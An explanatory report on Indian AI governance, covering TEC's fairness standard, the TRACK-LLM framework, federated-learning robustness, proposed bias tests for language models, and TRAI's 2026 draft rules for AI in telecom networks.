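TRACK-LLM is named after its four dimensions and stands for "Transparency, Risk Assessment, Context & Knowledge for Large Language Models". According to Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's *TRACK-LLM*, transparency concerns whether enough information is available about how a system works and what its limits are. Risk assessment covers what could go wrong when a developer builds the model into a particular product or workflow. Context is whether the answers suit the setting, and knowledge is whether the information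 in them is reliable.

The framework is meant to assess the application more than the underlying model. The same model might power a writing assistant, a school tutor and a health information service, and a wrong answer does far more damage in the last of these. Many applications also connect the model to search systems, company databases and other software, so a test of the model alone can miss faults. For example, if a pension office's chatbot answers questions from a document that is two years out of date, the model may do well on every benchmark and quote the document perfectly, but the pensioner will still get the wrong amount.

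In August 2026, the government described the framework to Parliament, according to press coverage that Amrita summarises. That account lists the original four parameters, in slightly different words, and a fifth, traceability, which is the ability to track an application's inputs, outputs and decisions. Traceability would help an investigator in the pension case find the outdated document.

Nearly two years after the project was selected, Amrita still lists it as under development and has not added framework documents or research results to the project's page. The dimensions have no published method, so people outside the project cannot tell how an assessor would measure "context", what result would be acceptable or whether two assessors would agree. Amrita also warns that TRACK-LLM does not certify or approve any model or application, and would do so only if the government agencies and project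 partners formally announced such a role.

### Privacy and attacks on shared training

TEC is working with IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi and IIT Dharwad on its third project, "Robust Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Models". It concerns federated learning, in which several organisations each train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. Hospitals could use this to build a diagnostic model without handing over patients' records.

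According to PIB, the aim is to develop algorithms for federated learning that still perform well under attack. Federated learning is vulnerable because the server cannot inspect the data behind each contribution. If nine hospitals each send a change of +1 to a setting in the model and a malicious tenth sends −100, the average is −9.1, so one hospital has outweighed the other nine. The median, or middle value, would be +1. But a hospital with unusual patients may send legitimate outliers, and a server that discards them would lose what the model could learn from that hospital's data. Hiding individual contributions from the server to protect privacy also makes bad ones harder to spot.

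PIB's table does not show how the four partners divide the work, so TEC's part is unclear. TEC has experience writing test procedures, which would be more useful for deciding how to measure resistance to attack than for designing the algorithms.

### The planned robustness standard

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps working under faulty, unusual or hostile inputs and changed conditions, and it includes resistance to attack. *MeitY, DoT at work on projects for fair AI development* (Suraksha P, 29 November 2024) reported that TEC had proposed a voluntary standard for rating the robustness of AI used in telecom networks and digital infrastructure. TEC invited comments until 15 December 2024.

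According to earlier press coverage in Sumability's *Government Drafting Norms to Evaluate AI Systems' Reliability and Recovery Time*, TEC was preparing a report on which AI applications to expect in telecom and digital infrastructure, which metrics could measure their robustness, and what the government should do to ensure it. Consultation with industry was to follow, and companies might certify themselves. IOD Global's *standardised set of norms for ai systems*, which summarises an Indian Express article, adds that they would be rated on measures such as the time taken to restore a system after hacking, malware or a breakdown. The coverage named connected cars, drones, satellite broadband and healthcare among the sectors concerned, a wider range than the consultation's title suggests.

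Recovery time is easy to measure and matters to customers, but it reflects only failures that somebody notices. An attacker who learns how to get fraudulent calls past an AI filter causes no outage, so there is no recovery to measure, and the filter could keep a perfect rating while letting the calls through.

A single test would also become outdated quickly. At a summit session in February 2026, Rajkumar Upadhyay, the head of C-DOT, the government's telecom research centre, described a system that blocks calls from abroad showing faked Indian numbers. India had been receiving 15 million such calls a day. Once the system blocked them, the callers switched to SIM cards from Cambodia, Indonesia and Myanmar. A robustness rating based only on faked Indian numbers would not have covered the new tactic.

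It is unclear whether the consultation led to a draft. BharatNet's *DoT Says, India Leading the Way in Drafting Global Standards* quotes Niraj Verma, a senior telecom department official, as saying that TEC was developing the standard, but gives no details of its method. At the same February 2026 session, TEC's head, Syed Tausif Abbas, presented a different voluntary standard, for reporting AI incidents in telecom networks. The session summary in Digital Watch's *AI Automation in Telecom* (2026) does not mention a robustness standard. This is weak evidence against a draft, because the session was about customer trust, though it would have been a natural occasion to announce one.

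The incident standard could supply some of the information needed for a robustness rating. Each report has 30 main fields, including the technology involved, the harm and the cause, and is classified by severity and the part of the network affected. With enough reports, TEC could see how telecom AI fails in practice and design tests around those failures. However, reporting is voluntary, and operators have little reason to publicise their own mistakes.

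A robustness standard for telecom would have an advantage over the fairness standard because TEC already writes the requirements for equipment that sellers must have certified by law. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends adding robustness, fairness and security risks to the mandatory certification of network components that use AI. The government could do this for a network controller that relies on AI, but it would first need to define "robust" by a test that a laboratory can run and the result needed to pass.

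## Use of the standard and its place in Indian AI policy, 2025 and 2026

The fairness standard has been public since July 2023, but its users are mostly the people who develop it. IIIT Delhi and TEC are building Nishpaksh around it with funding from MeitY, and TEC is writing its planned robustness standard along similar lines. The clearest sign of interest elsewhere is that a study group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has listed the Fairness Score and the Bias Index in a draft. None of these is an example of a bank, hospital or telecom operator using the standard to test its own system.

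*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that discussions in India about certifying systems against the standard, and proposals for university laboratories to carry out voluntary assessments, were "at an early stage". It mentions no certificate, accredited auditor or purchasing rule. Avinash Agarwal would probably have known of a certificate and mentioned it, because he helped devise the score and works for the department whose technical arm issued the standard. The Nishpaksh paper of January 2026 reports no audit of a working system.

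The ITU draft concerns the quality of conversational AI, such as a voice chatbot on a customer helpline. To use the two measures, an assessor would first have to define a favourable outcome, such as the bot resolving the caller's request. If it did so for 90% of Hindi speakers and 72% of Bhojpuri speakers, the statistical parity difference would be −0.18 and the disparate impact 0.80. The measures would show this gap, but not whether the bot was rude to the callers it failed to help. The text is still a draft, and even a finished ITU recommendation is not binding unless a government writes it into law.

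Niraj Verma of the telecom department has cited the standard while describing India as a leader in drafting global standards for trustworthy AI. Agarwal and Nene write that India considers the standard a benchmark for standards on other aspects of AI, but their only example is TEC's own work on robustness.

Much of the published analysis also shares an author, Avinash Agarwal, who co-wrote the 2022 proposal, the 2025 paper on extending the standard, the five-layer framework and the Nishpaksh paper. Manisha Nene, a co-author of two of these, works at a defence ministry institute. Their affiliations do not make the analysis wrong, and they are frank about the standard's narrow scope, but they have little reason to question whether the score is a good idea. NASSCOM and BSA, which are outside this group, did ask hard questions about the proposal and the draft, before the standard was final.

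### Five layers, with gaps at the top and bottom

Agarwal and Nene argue that AI governance often fails between the principle and the test. A law may demand fairness without telling an assessor what to measure. Their framework divides the path from one to the other into five layers, each more specific than the one above. They apply it to fairness in India as follows:

| Layer | Main responsibility | What India has for AI fairness |
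|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulations and policies | Governments, multilateral organisations | A national AI strategy and NITI Aayog's principles, but no AI law |
| Standards | Standards bodies | The fairness standard |
| Assessment procedures | Standards bodies | The fairness standard again, with its checklist, test methods and report template |
| Tools and metrics | Academia, researchers, industry | Nishpaksh, in development; the Fairness Score and Bias Index |
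| Certification | Developers, auditors | "Evolving" |

The middle layers depend largely on one TEC document, which fills two of them and supplies the metrics for a third. A weakness in that document, such as the heavy weight its score gives to disparate impact, would therefore affect the tool and then any certificate.

Uptake is low partly because no law obliges developers to test and, without recognised certificates, they get little commercial benefit from testing voluntarily. Agarwal and Nene contrast India's detailed but voluntary standard with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them for bias but does not prescribe detailed methods.

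To fix the bottom layer, they propose that leading universities act as independent auditors, since universities are less likely than companies to have corporate conflicts of interest. This is plausible, and it would begin to address BSA's complaint that India had no recognised AI auditors. Some conflicts would remain, however. IIIT Delhi, for example, would be auditing with a tool it helped to build, and any laboratory that charges developers has a reason to keep them as customers. TEC already designates laboratories to test telecom equipment and could apply similar checks to AI auditors.

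The certification gap extends beyond India. Agarwal and Nene find few third-party certification schemes anywhere, and their main example is CertifAIEd, run by the engineering association IEEE. They describe it inconsistently, saying in one passage that it certifies individuals and in another that it evaluates AI systems.

They present this case study, and a second on AI incident reporting, as validation of the framework. The case studies show that existing documents can be sorted into its five categories, but they don't show that a country with documents in all five would have fairer AI. The framework is still useful for identifying missing work. Applying it to incident reporting revealed a lack of common definitions and reporting formats, and TEC was already working on both. *Incident reporting is coming soon to an AI platform near you* (Grover, 2025) described TEC's draft standard in June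 2025, and *India’s Telecom Regulator Introduces a Framework to Document AI Incidents* (Bansal, 2025) reported that TEC had released the standard by December.

### The proposal to cover images, text and language models

The standard's narrow scope also hinders uptake, because many newer AI products do not make yes-or-no decisions from rows of data. In their 2025 paper, Agarwal and colleagues proposed adding tests for images, unstructured text and large language models.

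One technique for images is to record attributes such as age and gender for each photograph in a table and count how often each group appears. If 7,500 of 10,000 training faces are men, the counts make the imbalance obvious. The assessor could also use the table to compare a face-recognition system's error rates for men and women with the existing metrics. The technique's main weakness is that the assessor has to judge age or gender from a photograph, and caste isn't visible in one.

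For text, they suggest the Word Embedding Association Test. Language software often represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The test measures whether a word such as "engineer" is closer to a set of male words $A$ than to a set of female words $B$:

$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

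Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. If "engineer" has an average similarity of 0.42 to the male words and 0.30 to the female words, the result is 0.12, meaning it is closer to the male words. The full test compares such results for two sets of words, such as technical and caring professions. It detects stereotypes in the vectors but does not show whether decisions based on them are unfair. A recruitment tool built on those vectors might still shortlist men and women equally, or might discriminate for some other reason.

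An assessor can test a large language model for bias by comparing the probabilities it gives to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "the manager finished his report" and "the manager finished her report". A model that consistently gives the male version a higher probability has learned to associate management with men. An outside assessor may not be able to get these probabilities from a commercial chatbot, but can instead examine what it writes. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which ChatGPT associated leadership more strongly with men when it wrote letters of recommendation.

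Their examples are mostly about gender and use English words. Hindi uses the same third-person pronoun for "he" and "she" and often marks gender on the verb instead. An Indian test would need sentences written for each language, and probably pairs that differ only in a surname associated with a caste or religion.

The proposal also lacks a way to combine these results with the existing score. The Bias Index requires an ideal value for every metric and works best when the metrics share a scale. The word measure above ranges from −2 to 2, while a ratio between two sentence probabilities has no upper limit. Adding either to the present formula would repeat the problem that disparate impact already causes.

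TEC does not appear to have made the change. Later in 2025, Agarwal and Nene still described the extension as work in progress.

### MeitY, the Safety Institute and the Bureau of Indian Standards

TEC had little competition from other government bodies when it began its fairness work in 2022, but that has changed. In November 2025, MeitY published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which make recommendations under six pillars: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. An AI Governance Group and a Technology & Policy Expert Committee would provide strategic oversight, and an AI Safety Institute would handle technical validation and safety research.

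The India AI Governance Guidelines list fairness and equity among their seven principles, or "sutras". Like NITI Aayog's 2021 principles, they do not include a test for fairness, so a standard like TEC's is still useful. They also do not fill the legal gap in the five-layer framework. PIB's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes a principle-based approach that puts innovation ahead of restraint.

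Technical validation is close to what TEC wanted to do for AI in every sector. By adopting TEC's procedure, the Safety Institute would give the standard authority outside telecom, which TEC cannot do itself. If the institute wrote its own tests instead, hospitals and lenders would have less reason to use a telecom body's standard.

The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) is a more direct rival, since it sets national standards across industries. Its AI committee has a chairperson from IIT Bombay and members from companies and public research centres. BIS's *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* lists three meetings between April and September 2024. The bureau has been working to adopt ISO/IEC TR 24027, an international technical report on bias in AI systems and AI-aided decisions. According to Agarwal and Nene, the report outlines ways to measure bias at every stage of a system's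 life, and Europe has adopted it. A company that sells in both markets might well prefer it to an Indian procedure. BSA urged TEC in 2022 to follow international standards. TEC's document offers a rating and a report template, which matter more to someone issuing a certificate.

### TRAI's draft rules for AI in telecom

TEC's standards are most likely to become compulsory in telecom, where the regulator, TRAI, has been considering AI for years. TRAI (2023) published recommendations on AI on 20 July 2023, thirteen days after TEC released the fairness standard. It recommended an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, to oversee responsible AI and regulate its uses. *TRAI’s AI recommendations under government review* quotes the TRAI chairman as saying that officials were still considering the idea.

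On 30 October 2026 TRAI released draft AI guidelines, which are meant to apply MeitY's guidelines consistently in telecom, according to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). TRAI asked for comments by 27 November but seems to have extended the deadline, since its list of consultations still marked the draft as open on 5 December and included an extension letter.

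According to EconoTimes' *India’s TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026), the proposal covers licensed operators and companies authorised to build or run networks, if they use or plan to use AI in their networks or services. Each would need a board-approved AI policy, reviewed at least once every financial year. A committee led by a senior executive would handle AI governance and safety, and a designated officer would have to approve every system before use. The company would also have to carry out validation, conformity and impact assessments before deploying or modifying a system.

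The policy would rate systems as high, medium or low risk according to their importance to the network, their financial and operational effects, and their possible effects on consumers. TEC's fairness standard also has three levels, but they measure the risk of bias, so the two ratings can differ. A program that reroutes traffic after a cable break could be high risk under TRAI's ratings and low risk under TEC's. An operator would need to keep both ratings, because people might otherwise mistake a low bias rating for a general assurance of safety.

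Trai has proposed that all AI systems have human oversight under a mechanism defined in advance, according to Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026). Operators would also be accountable for the results of systems they buy, as well as those they build. This could increase demand for certification more than any official endorsement. An operator that is liable for a vendor's fraud filter has a good reason to ask the vendor for independent test results, the kind of demand TEC hoped for in 2022.

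Press coverage does not establish whether TRAI would require TEC's standards, which is the most important question for their future. Neither EconoTimes nor IANS mentions TEC, though short news stories often leave out technical references. A TEC standard would fit most naturally in the conformity assessment, which needs criteria for judging systems. If TRAI named the fairness standard there, operators would have to follow a procedure that is now voluntary. If it left the choice open, one board could adopt TEC's standard, another the ISO report and a third its own checklist.

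A requirement for AI could also come through the Department of Telecommunications. Its *Telecommunications (Standards, Conformity Assessment and Certification) Rules, 2025*, published as a draft for objections, deal with standards and certification in the sector. An AI requirement would fit more easily there than in guidelines on how companies govern themselves, though the draft's title does not indicate that the department is considering one.

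Making the fairness standard compulsory as it stands would cause problems. Assessors choose the thresholds, so an operator could follow every step and still set a limit that its system was sure to pass. The standard would also miss some unfairness that matters in telecom. In a September 2026 speech, TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, warned about automated systems that wrongly identify legitimate customers or calls as harmful (The Pioneer, *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI*, 2026). If a fraud filter blocked 1% of legitimate calls from cities and 2% from villages, the shares getting through would be 0.99 and 0.98. The equal opportunity difference would be 0.01, well within a tolerance of ±0.1, even though the filter blocked legitimate calls from villages at twice the rate.

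Fairness tests in telecom also need to cover different attributes from those in lending or hiring, such as where the villagers in this example live. Agarwal and colleagues warn that AI in future 6G networks could allocate capacity unfairly by geography or type of device. The standard's formulas can handle groups defined in these ways, but an assessor who tested only gender, race and age would miss the problem.

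TRAI's stated concerns fit the planned robustness standard at least as well. TRAI cites bias, but also model drift (changes in a system's behaviour over time) and deliberate attacks, all of which could weaken critical parts of the network. It cannot require the robustness standard until TEC publishes it.

TEC's incident standard is further along. TRAI wants companies to record and investigate every AI incident, grade its severity as critical, high, moderate or low, and report those in the top two grades in a prescribed format. It also proposes a central database of incidents and another of harms to telecom users and how companies resolved them. TEC's standard already sets out a report for such incidents, and using it would save operators from describing the same failure in two incompatible ways. TRAI has not yet set the reporting deadlines, according to the Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight,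 Incident Reporting Mandatory*, and its draft gives no date for a final decision.
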